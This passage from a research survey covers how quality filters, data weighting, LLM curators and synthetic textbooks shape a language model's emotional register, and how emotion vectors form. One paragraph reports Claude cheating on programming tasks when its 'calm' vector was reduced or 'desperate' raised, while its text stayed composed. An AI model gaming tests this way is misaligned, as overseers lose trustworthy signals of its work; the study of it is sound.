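Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered a piece's score by about 5 percentage points. Subject matter had a much larger effect. A piece entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 points higher than one about food, while a piece about Christmas, clothes and holidays scored about 6 points lower than one about food. A student who wrote in the first person about her family's Christmas would lose about 11 points compared with an impersonal piece about food of the same length. These features explained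 only a third of the variation in scores, so many pieces would not follow the pattern.

Each doubling of a text's length also raised its score by about 9 points, which puts short posts and messages at a disadvantage. Word-list filters are biased against long texts, so a developer who uses both would tend to lose brief personal posts to the quality classifier and long, frank memoirs to the word list.

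A similar pattern appeared in 12,100 essays from an English exam for non-native speakers. The essay question predicted the classifier's score far better than the examiners' marks did. Essays on whether advertisements exaggerate the quality of products scored much higher than essays on whether it is best to travel in a group, a question that tends to prompt personal stories. This fits the idea that personal experience lowers scores, although news and reference works may simply cover commerce more often than travel companions.

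Literary merit didn't prevent low scores either. Among books that had won a Pulitzer Prize, the classifier scored nonfiction and novels higher than poetry and plays. It scored the prizewinning poetry and drama below a set of self-published fiction that the researchers call fan fiction. Poetry and drama are two of the forms in which writers express emotion most directly, but their low scores may instead be due to their unusual layouts and phrasing. A model trained on the filtered text would have fewer examples of laments and staged quarrels, but still plenty of grief and conflict in novels.

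The classifier also gave higher scores to school newspapers from richer, more urban and better-educated areas. Each effect was modest. For example, doubling local home values raised a newspaper's average score by about 1 point. The effects could still matter for emotional register, because people from different places and backgrounds may use different words for anger or affection. A filter might remove some communities' ways of expressing these emotions, even if other expressions of them remain in the corpus.

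These results cover only one classifier, and the school newspapers are a narrow kind of writing. The pronoun effect in particular may not apply to DCLM-fasttext, which was trained to favour text resembling forum answers and chatbot conversations, where "I" and "you" are common.

### Books, Wikipedia and toxic output

In the study that also varied toxicity filtering, Longpre and colleagues tested whether a quality filter makes a model less hostile, as it should if "quality" simply meant emotionally flat. They used the classifier from PaLM and GLaM to remove the lowest-scoring documents from C4, and trained a separate model at each of four thresholds. An inverse filter removed the highest-scoring documents instead.

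The filtered models and the model trained with the inverse filter all produced more toxic text than the unfiltered one, so toxicity doesn't simply rise or fall with the quality score. High- and low-quality documents also differed little in profanity, toxicity or sexual content. Quality filtering made models about 2% better at recognising toxic language, whereas toxicity filtering made them worse. Text that resembles Wikipedia and books evidently contains enough hostility for a model to learn to produce and recognise it.

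The filters had mixed effects on question answering. The table shows changes relative to the unfiltered model for some of the areas tested, and the average change across all of them.

| Text removed | Text kept | Books | Wikipedia | Academic | Common sense | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest quality | 73% | +2.1% | −5.0% | −2.7% | +1.2% | −3.1% |
| Lowest quality | 91% | −2.2% | +1.2% | +6.4% | +4.7% | +2.5% |
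| Lowest quality | 84% | −4.0% | −1.2% | −0.3% | +3.2% | +1.0% |
| Lowest quality | 73% | −3.5% | −0.3% | +1.0% | +1.9% | +1.2% |
| Lowest quality | 46% | −6.7% | −1.2% | +0.8% | +2.0% | +0.7% |

Scores rose in most areas at most filter thresholds, but scores on book questions fell at every threshold, by between 2.2% and 6.7%. It is doubtful that they fell because the filter removed storytelling a model needs to understand fiction. In another experiment in the same study, removing all the books from the Pile raised the score on book questions by 1.0%, and removing legal text raised it by 3.8%. These questions seem to be a poor test of what a model learns from books, so the drop is at most weak evidence that quality filtering harms emotional range.

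The experiments that removed one source at a time from the Pile are more informative about tone. The researchers measured toxic output after toxic openings, harmless openings, and prompts about gender, race and religion.

| Source removed | Text left | After toxic openings | After harmless openings | After prompts about identity | Combined change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 88.9% | 45.4% | 4.6% | 0 |
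| Wikipedia | 98% | 89.0% | 49.4% | 4.8% | +4.2 |
| Books | 93% | 87.4% | 43.5% | 4.0% | −6.2 |
| OpenWebText | 93% | 88.0% | 42.1% | 4.3% | −5.2 |

Wikipedia made up only about 2% of the training text, but removing it raised the share of harmless openings that led to toxic output from 45.4% to 49.4%. Each setting had only one training run, so some of this increase could be chance. However, removing legal, academic or medical research text moved the same figure by 1 point or less, so a 4-point change is probably real. Toxic output after toxic openings hardly changed, as we would expect if calm text mainly affects the model's default tone rather than its ability to produce hostile text.

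The combined score makes the result for books look clearer than it is. That score appears to average the percentage changes on the three tests, so most of it comes from a small drop after prompts about identity, from 4.6% (±0.7 points) to 4.0% (±0.8 points). The drop after harmless openings was only about 2 points, but all three measures moved in the same direction, which fits the amount of profanity and sex in the Pile's books.

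A classifier that treats both Wikipedia and books as examples of good writing combines two sources that seem to have opposite effects on hostility. Such a filter probably replaces the emotion of blogs and messages with that of edited prose, rather than simply removing emotion. A base model trained on the filtered text could then write a deathbed scene more convincingly than a late-night text to a friend. Comparing the model's loss on published fiction and private letters would test this. FineWeb-Edu is closer to the common idea of a filter that flattens tone, because its ratings favour educational text and it keeps little fiction, but the toxicity results from PaLM's classifier may not apply to it.

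### Weighting text instead of discarding it

A single threshold requires very different kinds of writing, such as a diary and a physics lesson, to reach the same score, even though people would judge them by different standards. Some newer pipelines avoid part of this problem. The one in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) first separates general English web pages from science, code and mathematics, and then filters each group differently. Diaries are then filtered separately from physics lessons, but still together with news articles and company pages.

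Each of the 200 buckets in the open Marin project combines one of 40 topics with one of five quality bands, and Marin sets the quality thresholds separately for types of content such as prose and code. Held argues that relatively low-quality documents can still be useful, because much of what a model will encounter in use is messy. If g is the share of, say, grieving text in the training mix, then

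g = Σ_b w_b g_b

where w_b is the weight of bucket b, meaning its share of the training text, and g_b is the share of grieving text in that bucket. A strict threshold sets the weight of every low-quality bucket to zero. Marin can leave some of those weights above zero, so a clumsy but heartfelt post has a chance of staying in.

How weighting affects emotional writing depends on the benchmarks that developers use to set the weights. When Wettig and colleagues optimised the mix for MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, pages about social life fell from 4.8% of the text to 0.1%. Optimising for HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, raised them to 6.1%. Optimising for both tests kept social life at about 5% but cut creative writing from 1.9% to 0.3%. Weighting can therefore cut fiction as severely as a quality filter. A developer who cared about emotional range could also measure loss on letters,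 memoirs and stories when setting the weights, and the same method would then find weights that preserve them.

Wettig and colleagues also combined the two approaches. They fixed the share of each topic and format, then used FineWeb-Edu to choose the best-scoring pages within each. Average accuracy on nine benchmarks rose from 54.2% to 56.2%, and perplexity on ordinary web text fell from 14.7 to 13.8. A developer could use the same method to guarantee a share for personal blogs, but the classifier would still select the most educational ones, so the quota would preserve the blog format better than its emotional register.

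Marin is also limited because most of its tokens come from a few large open datasets. Their makers may already have filtered out many personal pages, which no weighting can restore.

### Language models as curators

The newest pipelines let a language model make more of the filtering decisions. In *ReScraper* (2026), a small model extracts the main text from each page, then keeps it, edits out noisy parts, deletes it or, if it is informative but poorly written, rewrites it. A badly spelled account of a divorce may not count as informative, which would make the model more likely to delete it. If the model rewrote it instead, the account could lose the rawness that made it a useful example of distress.

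In *Generative Curation Yields Bigger and Better Data for Pretraining LLMs*, Liang (2026) replaces the text-extraction rules and the quality classifier with a language model. Following a written description of useful training data, the model turns each raw web page into training text or discards it. From the same pool of pages, this method, GC-LLM, produced 13.5 times as many tokens as DCLM and 1.3 times as many as the pipeline behind NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC. The Nemotron-CC pipeline combines several classifiers to keep a more varied selection and rephrases low-quality pages.

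The larger yield could greatly affect the range of registers a model can produce. GC-LLM would keep less personal writing than DCLM only if the share of such writing in its output fell below a thirteenth of the share in DCLM's selection. Unless the description of useful text strongly disfavours personal writing, a model trained on the full output should therefore see many more examples of it. The model's default tone depends on the share itself, which could rise or fall.

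GC-LLM kept more text, and models trained on its output had up to 12.9% lower loss per byte than models trained on either alternative. The comparison covered three model sizes, up to 2.9 billion parameters, and two test suites. It doesn't show how well the models predict emotional text.

Running a language model over the whole web would be very expensive, so Liang trained a series of three small models to imitate its decisions and used them to build a dataset of 17.1 trillion tokens. The small models agreed with the language model on 94.6% of decisions about whether to keep a page, but poems, diaries and love letters are rare enough that the small models could disagree with it on most of them without lowering that figure much.

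The main advantage of a written specification for emotional register is that developers can describe what they want in words. To make an older classifier keep angry letters, they would have to find thousands of good ones to use as reference text. In a specification, they could add a sentence saying that sincere personal writing is useful even when it is crude or teaches nothing. The language model might still apply that sentence badly, for example by treating a distressed person's rambling or repetition as noise. Developers could check for this by having people label a sample of emotional pages and comparing their labels with the model's for each emotion.

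## Synthetic textbooks and rewritten web pages

A filter can only select from text that people have already written. Developers who want more explanatory text than the web contains now use language models to write it, either as synthetic textbooks or as rewritten web pages. Using this text can change a model's emotional register more than filtering does, because it adds a new voice as well as leaving out some of the old text.

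### How developers make synthetic text

Developers choose a topic or a seed page, prompt a generator model to write about it, discard faulty output and mix the rest with human text. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025), a study from Meta, includes the prompts used. To make textbooks, the researchers gave a page from Common Crawl to Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small assistant model, and asked it to outline a ten-chapter textbook using the page's information. The model then wrote each chapter from the outline alone, for schoolchildren, college students, experts or the general public. The researchers removed output that was much too short or too long.

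One of the outlines is for a textbook on the Baltimore Orioles' spring training, with chapters on the baseball team's facilities and injuries and a closing list of key takeaways. Very little of the seed page's mood could carry over into the textbook, because the outline keeps the page's topics but not its phrasing.

Rephrasing stays closer to the source. Kang and colleagues asked the same model to turn each page into either a full article in the style of Wikipedia or a list of questions and answers. They show a sample based on a product page for a Porsche engine part. The rewritten article keeps the measurements but adds that the part is "an ideal choice" for improving the car, which the original doesn't say. So rewriting can remove the writer's own tone and can also add a mildly upbeat one.

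### From phi-1 to current corpora

Microsoft's phi models made textbook data well known. The first, phi-1, wrote computer code. In *Textbooks Are All You Need*, Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained it on 6 billion tokens of code and related text, filtered for educational value, and under 1 billion tokens of Python textbooks written by GPT-3.5. They warned that simply asking a model for a textbook, even with varied instructions, tends to produce the same ideas because models favour the most probable wording, so they varied the topics and intended readers. Their concern was coding, but repeated requests for a sad story could also produce stories that express sadness in much the same way.

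In *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023), Li, Bubeck and colleagues extended the method to ordinary language with phi-1.5. They chose 20,000 topics and generated about 20 billion tokens of textbook-like text on science, daily life and theory of mind (the ability to understand what other people think and feel). The only human-written data was the filtered code from phi-1's training set.

| Model or dataset | Year | Synthetic text | Human text used with it |
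|---|---|---|---|
| phi-1 | 2023 | At most about a seventh of the pretraining data | Filtered code |
| phi-1.5 | 2023 | At least 80% of the tokens in training | Filtered code |
| Cosmopedia | 2024 | 25 billion tokens, all synthetic | Chosen by each user |
| phi-4 | 2024 | 40%, plus 15% rewritten web text | Web pages, books, papers and code |
| FinePhrase | 2026 | 486 billion tokens, all rewritten web text | Chosen by each user |

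*Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) describes 50 types of synthetic data totalling about 400 billion tokens. Phi-4 trained on about 10 trillion tokens, so it must have processed the synthetic text ten times or more on average. According to *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025), a smaller model's 5-trillion-token corpus included the same text, so patterns in one set of generated documents can spread to several base models.

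Cosmopedia, an open dataset from Hugging Face, covers more genres. The survey *Small Language Models* (2024) lists its contents as textbooks, blog posts, stories, forum posts and how-to articles, all written by the assistant model Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the stories are meant to teach common sense and everyday knowledge, and that their seeds came from two collections of synthetic instructions. The stories may therefore describe feelings mainly when these help explain what someone does.

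Many developers have since moved from writing new text to rephrasing existing pages. According to *BeyondWeb* (2025), this is because small models can rewrite pages with little compute, and the pages supply more variety than a large model would invent. Interest in textbooks continues, however. *Beyond Rephrasing* (2026) reports improvements from organising synthetic textbooks at the level of whole books for midtraining, though with only one training run per condition.

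Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) made the most systematic comparison of rewriting prompts in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* They trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on 21 billion tokens each, half rewritten text and half educational web text, and averaged each model's scores on 12 benchmarks.

| Rewriting prompt | Average score |
|---|---|
| Maths problem | 15.3 |
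| Table with a question | 14.8 |
| List of frequently asked questions | 14.5 |
| Tutorial | 14.3 |
| Continuation in the page's own style | 13.7 |
| Rewrite in the original author's voice | 13.7 |
| Wikipedia style | 13.1 |
| No rewriting (DCLM web text) | 13.8 |

The two prompts most likely to preserve a writer's voice did no better than unaltered web text. The four formats with the least room for a voice did best, and Niklaus and colleagues used them to build FinePhrase. They didn't exclude any topics, so a page about a miscarriage could stay in the data as a list of frequently asked questions, though it would probably lose the way the writer expressed her grief.

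The benchmarks tested knowledge, reading, maths and common sense, so a loss of emotional range would not have directly lowered the average score. But the structured formats did worse than DCLM on HellaSwag, where tables scored 7.7 and DCLM scored 9.3. Optimising a data mix for HellaSwag also favours pages about social life, so this result suggests that lessons and tables are a poor substitute for ordinary writing about daily life.

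### What a textbook-trained model writes

phi-1.5 shows what happens when nearly all of a model's prose is synthetic. Li and colleagues released it as a base model, so its output reflects its pretraining data fairly directly.

Li and colleagues wrote 86 prompts to draw out toxic or biased text and graded the replies by hand. phi-1.5 failed on 34, compared with 50 for Falcon-7B and 54 for Llama 2 7B, two base models trained mostly on web text. They credit the absence of web data. Microsoft likewise reported that phi-2, a later base model trained on synthetic and web text, did better on toxicity and bias than open models that had gone through alignment training. But Falcon and Llama 2 also differ from phi-1.5 in size and many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of synthetic text. phi-1.5 also still failed on 40% of the prompts, so it could produce hostile or prejudiced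 text without being trained on the angry parts of the web.

The sample outputs are more informative about tone. Li and colleagues asked each model to continue a sentence about what an AI would do first on becoming self-aware. Falcon-7B's continuation had the AI killing people, and Llama 2's had it swearing as it tried to work out what it was. phi-1.5's began with the AI trying to understand human motives, then explained theory of mind and ended with a paragraph starting "In conclusion".

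Another prompt introduces Sebastien, who feels gloomy because it is raining in London in July. phi-1.5's output mentions his low spirits, then summarises his career, lists the sights he will visit and ends with the moral that there is always something to look forward to. When asked for a polite and a rude review of a video game that damaged a laptop, the model produced a polite one calling the game "a terrible experience" and a rude one calling it "a waste of time and money". The rude review contains no insults or swearing and is hardly ruder than the polite one.

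These samples suggest that the model can express only a narrow range of emotion, in addition to having a calm default tone. Two of the prompts call for a particular emotion, and the model quickly drifts back to pleasant explanation. The evidence is limited, because there are only a handful of samples, the developers chose them for other purposes, and a model with 1.3 billion parameters writes poorly in any style.

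The same model, phi-1.5, did well on questions about feelings. It scored 52.6% on SIQA, a multiple-choice test about social situations that includes questions about how people would react or feel, while a sister model of the same size trained only on filtered web text and code scored 41.4%. Some of the gap may come from exercises in the synthetic textbooks that resemble test questions. But the result fits the idea that models can learn about emotion from textbooks without learning to sound emotional.

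### Why the register can narrow

One cause is genre. A textbook on grief, like the educational pages that FineWeb-Edu selects, mostly explains grief and rarely contains sentences such as "I keep setting two places at dinner." This would be true even if people had written the textbooks.

The other cause is the model that generates the text. GPT-3.5, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct are all post-trained assistants, so their writing tends to be polite, balanced and reassuring. A base model trained on their text learns those habits too, even if the text is a story or a blog post.

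Abdin and colleagues present part of this as a benefit. They note that web forums are written very differently from chats with a language model, so a model may fail to recall a fact in a chat if its training data included that fact only in forum posts. They therefore favour rewriting such facts in the style of a language model. This makes the facts easier to retrieve, but it also replaces the forum's tone with an assistant's.

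A base model trained on synthetic text absorbs the effects of post-training from the model that wrote the text. Researchers who compare a base model with its assistant version to find out how post-training changed its emotions would underestimate the change if the base model already sounded like an assistant. Ordinary web text has a weaker form of the same influence, now that people publish text written by chatbots.

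*Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025) describes a way to avoid this by training the generator only on the pretraining documents, so no human preferences or assistant conversations shape the new text. That would remove the assistant's tone, but the generator would still reproduce the original documents' balance of emotions.

How much the inherited tone matters depends on the share of human text in the mix. Suppose a fraction α of the training text is synthetic. A model that learned the mix perfectly would, after an opening c, continue in the generator's style with probability

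w(c) = αG(c) / (αG(c) + (1 − α)H(c))

where G(c) and H(c) are how common that opening is in generated and human text. Take α = 0.4, phi-4's share of purely synthetic text. If a neutral opening is equally common in both kinds of text, the model continues in the generator's style 40% of the time. If a furious opening is ten times rarer in generated text, that falls to about 6%. The default tone therefore shifts a lot, while the model can still reach human anger when the prompt is angry enough. When α = 1, w(c) is always 1, and only the generator's version of anger is left.

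Small models may blend the two styles. The calculation also assumes that filters have left some furious text in the human-written part of the training mix.

### Measured differences between human and generated text

The best evidence on how rewriting affects personal expression comes from a study of writing assistance, not pretraining. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro polish texts by people whose personality, empathy and other traits had been measured with questionnaires. The meaning changed little, with 87% of rewritten texts scoring above 0.95 out of 1 for similarity to the originals. Variation between texts in writing complexity fell by 21% to 50% in the cases where the drop was significant.

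They then trained classifiers on the original texts to infer the writers' traits, and ran the classifiers on the rewritten texts. The table gives F1 scores, a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect.

| Trait | Original text | Rewritten text | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality | 0.658 | 0.602 | 0.514 |
| Empathy | 0.657 | 0.603 | 0.541 |

The drops look small because the classifiers were never far above chance, but rewriting removed about 39% of their advantage over guessing for personality and about 47% for empathy. The classifiers had not been trained on chatbot-style text, which may explain some of the loss, so the signals may have changed form instead of vanishing. Rewriting also skewed the classifiers' errors, making authors seem more agreeable but less extraverted and, on most measures, less empathic, which sounds like a polite and slightly distant writer.

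People who scored higher on neuroticism used more negative emotion words, and rewriting barely changed that correlation (0.190 before, 0.199 after). But women's greater use of negative emotion words largely disappeared, as did the link between disgust words and agreeableness. Rewriting therefore seems to keep some broad emotional signals and lose some finer ones. The study used mild prompts, such as requests for better grammar. Rewriting text as a Wikipedia article or a table would probably remove more of these signals.

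Comparisons of text that models write from scratch give a similar picture. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, collected answers from 12 models to questions that people had also answered. They measured how little an answer's phrasing overlapped with the rest of its collection, and human answers scored 89.2 out of 100 against 79.6 for the models. The models' answers were about three times as long, which gives phrases more chances to match. The researchers also fitted a standard curve for vocabulary growth,

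V(n) = Knᵝ

where V is the number of different words in the first n tokens and K and β are fitted constants. Human vocabulary grew much faster than that of any model. Differences in meaning were much smaller, with scores of 0.97 for people and 0.95 for models, so the narrowing was mostly in wording.

Schaffelder and Gatt then fine-tuned two Llama models, training the finished models further on a small dataset. Versions trained on several models' answers predicted human answers better than versions trained on only one model's answers. If the same holds in pretraining, using several generators would lessen the narrowing, but if the generators are all assistants, their text may still have the same emotional patterns.

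There is less direct evidence on emotion. In *Is AI Catching Up to Human Expression?* (2026), emotion classifiers trained on human text did much worse on AI-written text, and classifiers trained on AI-written text failed to capture the emotional tone of human text. The second result suggests that generated text is a poor source for learning how people express emotion, which is a concern for synthetic pretraining. But a classifier trained on a small labelled set is much more limited than a base model, so the result may not apply to base models.

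*DSIPA* (2026) reports that when a model rewrites texts in a neutral tone, sentiment changes more in human-written texts than in model-written ones. One possible reason is that the model-written texts were less emotional to begin with.

The evidence on whether generated text is more cheerful than human writing is mixed. Pyreddy and Zaman (2025), in *EmoXpt*, found that ChatGPT's replies to tweets about AI were more consistently positive than people's comments. But *Consistency of Responses and Continuations Generated by Large Language Models* (2025) compared model-written social media text with human posts and concluded that the models had a limited ability to convey positive emotion. Both findings could be true if assistants' writing is reliably pleasant but rarely expresses intense joy.

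### Loss on human text

The Meta study by Kang and colleagues tests how well models trained on synthetic text predict human writing. The researchers trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. Each model's training data was unfiltered web text, one kind of synthetic text (textbooks, Wikipedia-style articles or questions and answers), or a mixture.

Models trained only on synthetic textbooks had notably higher loss than models trained only on web text, especially when there was little training data. A mix with one third textbooks did better than pure web text once training passed about 20 billion tokens, but a mix with two thirds textbooks did worse. Rephrased web text was safer than textbooks, though on its own it was no better than ordinary web text. When it made up a third of the mix, models reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster with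 larger amounts of training data.

The researchers also searched for the best share of each kind of text. It was consistently about 30% for Wikipedia-style rephrasing, and it fell from about 50% towards 30% for questions and answers as the models and datasets grew. For textbooks, it was often under 5% at small scales and rose with scale, but mostly stayed below the share for rephrased text.

These results fit the idea that textbooks leave out much of what people write, but they don't show that emotion is among the missing parts. Kang and colleagues averaged the loss over 15 sets of English text. Four of these consist mainly of books or film and television subtitles, and the others include patents, court opinions and medical papers. If all 15 sets counted equally, a rise in loss of 0.30 on those four alone would raise the average by only 0.08. A model could therefore get much worse at predicting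 dialogue and fiction with little effect on the average. The whole increase could also come from patents. Some of the loss came from tokens unrelated to emotion, such as blank lines and Danish words, that were common in the test sets but rare in the training text. Publishing the loss for each set would easily show which kinds of text account for the increase.

The textbook penalty may also shrink with scale. Kang and colleagues fitted the equation

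L(N, D) = A/N^a + B/D^b + E

where N is the model's size, D is the amount of training data, and E is the loss that would remain if both were unlimited. Their estimate of E was lower for textbooks alone than for web text alone. This is a long extrapolation from small models, and their projections for a fixed model size still had textbooks alone doing worse than web text at 8 trillion tokens.

Niklaus and colleagues found a much higher best share, with benchmark scores peaking when 60% to 80% of the mix was synthetic. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the two studies used different human text and measured different things. Kang and colleagues measured how well a model predicts human writing, while benchmarks mostly test knowledge and reasoning. A developer who chooses the share by benchmark score could therefore use about twice as much synthetic text as is best for predicting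 human writing.

### Plain words and requested emotions

Textbook-style text usually has simple sentences, common words and a narrow range of subjects. In *Rethinking the Role of Text Complexity in Language Model Pretraining*, Velasco and Roque (2025) separated the effects of simple language from those of subject matter by keeping the content nearly constant. They had Llama 3.1 8B simplify about 2 billion tokens of educational web text, one paragraph at a time, and trained models with 28 million to 500 million parameters on either the original or the simplified version. Simplification cut the number of different words from 5.23 million to 2.76 million.

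After fine-tuning on seven language-understanding tasks, the two sets of models performed about equally well. Without fine-tuning, the models trained on simple text did better on grammar, and those trained on the original text did better on world knowledge and on tracking people and objects in a passage. Plain wording therefore does little general harm, so the high loss of Kang's textbook models more likely comes from what textbooks cover and how they cover it than from easy vocabulary.

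None of these tests measured emotional writing, and one of the study's own examples shows that simplification can weaken the emotion in a text. In the original, the writer describes sitting in the office "feeling so bad" about not having told a man that his remarks were out of line. The simplified version says the writer was "feeling bad" for not speaking up, which keeps the emotion and its cause but leaves out the office and makes the feeling less intense. If this happened across a whole corpus, a model trained on it could learn which emotions fit which situations and still underestimate how strongly people express them.

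The main argument that synthetic text need not flatten emotion is that developers can control its content through their prompts. In 2023, for example, Ronen Eldan and Yuanzhi Li generated TinyStories, a dataset of short stories that use only words a three- or four-year-old would know. According to Gunasekar and colleagues, each prompt included a random set of words that the story had to combine, which was meant to make the stories varied. A model with only 10 million parameters could learn to write coherent English from them. The corpus was wholly synthetic but consisted of stories rather than lessons, which shows that developers can choose genres other than the textbook when they generate data.

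*Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models* (2026) uses a broader version of this method to teach grammar. Its prompts draw at random from a list of genres and subgenres and from the 10,000 most common content words. By adding an emotion, an intensity and a speaker to each prompt, a developer could request a jealous letter or a bitter argument between sisters as easily as a textbook chapter. Developers already generate synthetic documents for specific purposes, such as depicting AI systems that behave well.

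Requesting an emotion doesn't guarantee a convincing version of it, though. The phi-1.5 reviews show how weak a requested emotion can be, and a stronger generator may still write an assistant's version of anger. Generators that follow instructions closely can also be repetitive. When Niklaus and colleagues asked several models to write maths problems, 7,619 of 10,000 outputs from a small Qwen 3 model began with the same word. SmolLM2 followed the requested format less reliably but varied its openings far more, and models trained on its text scored higher. A corpus of requested emotions could be similarly repetitive, with thousands of angry letters that all build to the same measured complaint. Developers could check for this by comparing the variety and intensity of the synthetic letters with those of real ones, and by testing whether training on the synthetic letters makes a model better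 at predicting real angry letters.

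## How the scarcity of a kind of text changes a model's internal representations

Filters and synthetic textbooks make some kinds of emotional text rarer in a model's training data, which could change how the model represents emotions internally as well as how often it expresses them. Developers use internal representations to detect what a model is doing and to adjust it, so a less distinct representation of despair would make despair harder to monitor or control. The evidence comes from two separate lines of research, one mapping emotion representations in finished models and the other testing what happens when toxic text or particular facts are rare in the training data.

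### Emotion vectors in Claude

For each token a language model processes, every layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A concept often corresponds to a direction in the space of these numbers, and activations that point further in that direction represent the concept more strongly. Anthropic looked for the directions that correspond to 171 emotion words in its assistant model Claude Sonnet 4.5, and calls these directions emotion vectors.

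The researchers first had the model write one-paragraph stories in which a character feels a particular emotion. They used 100 topics and asked for 12 stories on each topic for each emotion, or about 205,000 stories in total. They then ran the stories back through the model and averaged its activations from the 50th token of each story onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. The vector for emotion e is

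vₑ = āₑ − ā

where āₑ is the average activation over the stories about that emotion and ā is the average over all the emotions. The subtraction removes what the stories have in common, such as being short pieces of fiction. The researchers also removed from each vector the main directions along which activations vary in emotionally neutral text, because these have little to do with emotion.

The 171 vectors differ most along an axis that runs from fear and panic to joy and optimism, which accounts for about a quarter of the variation. A second axis separates calm, reflective states from angry or playful ones. For the 45 emotions that people had rated in an earlier psychological study, positions on the first axis correlated with ratings of valence at 0.81, and positions on the second correlated with ratings of arousal at 0.66.

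Emotion vectors also affect what the model does. In one test, Claude faced programming tasks that it could pass only by cheating. Reducing the "calm" vector made cheating more common and filled the model's text with capitalised outbursts. Increasing the "desperate" vector raised cheating by as much, but the text sometimes stayed composed and methodical. Tone is therefore an unreliable guide to a model's internal representations, and a model trained on filtered text may write calmly while still representing desperation strongly.

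### Evidence that the vectors come from pretraining

Anthropic concludes that the model largely inherits these vectors from pretraining, because tracking emotion helps a model predict text, and that post-training changes how strongly each one activates. This doesn't prove that the vectors largely originate in pretraining, since they come from a model that had already been through post-training.

Base models provide better evidence. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, applied Anthropic's method to the base version of Gemma 2 27B. As in Claude, the main axis tracked valence. The second tracked arousal, but this link disappeared when Hollowell recalculated the axes from the 45 rated emotions alone, so he didn't count it as replicated. In his later study of six Gemma 2 models, he compared the similarities between all pairs of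 emotions in each base model with those in its post-trained version. They agreed at above 0.99, where 1 means identical, so the base models already had almost the whole arrangement.

*Where Do Models Find Happiness?* reports a replication in two post-trained models, Apertus-8B, whose training data is public, and Google's Gemma-4-E4B. The correlation with valence peaked at 0.76 in Apertus and 0.83 in Gemma. Each peak is the best result from 30 or more layers, so neither is directly comparable with Anthropic's figure, which comes from a single layer about two-thirds of the way through Claude. The correlation with arousal never exceeded 0.45. Valence was strongest in the first half of Gemma's network and then faded, but it was almost absent in Apertus until halfway through.

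The two models differ in architecture, training data and post-training, so the study can't show which of these caused the differences. It suggests that a valence axis can form under quite different training recipes. None of these studies trained otherwise identical models on different amounts of emotional text, which would be necessary to find out how much a model needs.

Models may need very little emotional writing to learn some of the structure. Every language model has an embedding table, which stores a list of numbers for each token that stays the same in every context. Hollowell built emotion vectors from these tables alone, and in all six Gemma 2 models the vectors' main axis correlated with human valence ratings at 0.48 to 0.51. Its correlation with arousal was 0.12 to 0.18, which could be due to chance.

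Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, went further by analysing the text without a language model. He represented each story by the average of its words' GloVe vectors. GloVe is an older method that gives each word a fixed vector based on the words that tend to appear near it, in this case across 6 billion tokens of Wikipedia and newswire text. Each story depicted one of 12 emotions, and the model that wrote it was told never to name the emotion. The GloVe vectors identified the right emotion 41.5% of the time, compared with 8.3% for random guessing. They also did well on human-written comments, even after Barenholtz removed every comment that contained an emotion word or a synonym.

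GloVe was trained on encyclopedia articles and news, which are close to the text some quality classifiers rate highly, and that text still shows which words go with which emotions. A quality filter that removes most blogs and diaries is therefore unlikely to erase a model's distinction between pleasant and unpleasant emotions. Filtering may affect arousal more, because arousal seems to depend more on context.

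Barenholtz's result also suggests caution about what emotion vectors prove. If researchers can identify an emotion from a model's activations, the model may represent that emotion in a rich sense, or it may only track associated vocabulary. Researchers can learn more by removing the vectors and seeing what the model can no longer do. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) removed the directions for eight emotions from two small Qwen models and tested how well the models classified tweets as positive or negative. This reduced accuracy by 2.4 percentage points more in one model, and 1.1 points more in the other, than removing random directions that changed the activations by the same amount. With film reviews, the extra loss was smaller and not statistically significant. Emotion directions therefore contributed only a little to judging sentiment in these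 models.

The choice of test stories is another problem for anyone studying filters. Anthropic and Hollowell both used stories that Claude wrote. A base model trained on synthetic textbooks might represent grief well when an assistant writes about it but badly when a real mourner does, and these stories would not reveal the weakness. Hollowell partly addressed this by running Gemma on 47,000 documents from other sources. In the 723 documents that activated the emotion vectors most, emotions with similar vectors also tended to activate on the same words. The arrangement of emotions is therefore not just a product of Claude's stories, although documents chosen for strong activation may leave out emotional writing that the model represents poorly.

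### Why rare features may overlap with others

A feature is anything a model represents, such as a language, a topic or an emotion. A model has to represent far more features than its activations have dimensions. In a space with M dimensions, at most M directions can all be at right angles to each other, so if a model represents more than M features, some of their directions have to overlap. Researchers call this superposition.

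*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* proposes that features which are rare in the training data overlap more with others. It defines the entanglement of feature i as the largest absolute cosine between its direction and that of any other feature:

Eᵢ = maxⱼ≠ᵢ |vᵢ · vⱼ|

where each v is a direction of length 1. Entanglement is 0 if a feature's direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 if it lies on the same line as another.

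Entanglement causes side effects when developers steer a model. Adding an amount α of direction vᵢ to the activations also changes how strongly they point along vⱼ by α(vᵢ · vⱼ). If the directions for despair and medical language had a cosine of 0.8, reducing despair by 10 units would also reduce medical language by 8 units, so the model might become worse at discussing medicine. With a cosine of 0.1, medical language would fall by only 1 unit.

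When there are more features than dimensions, some entanglement is unavoidable. A result called the Welch bound gives a minimum for the most entangled feature:

maxᵢ Eᵢ ≥ √((N − M) / ((N − 1)M))

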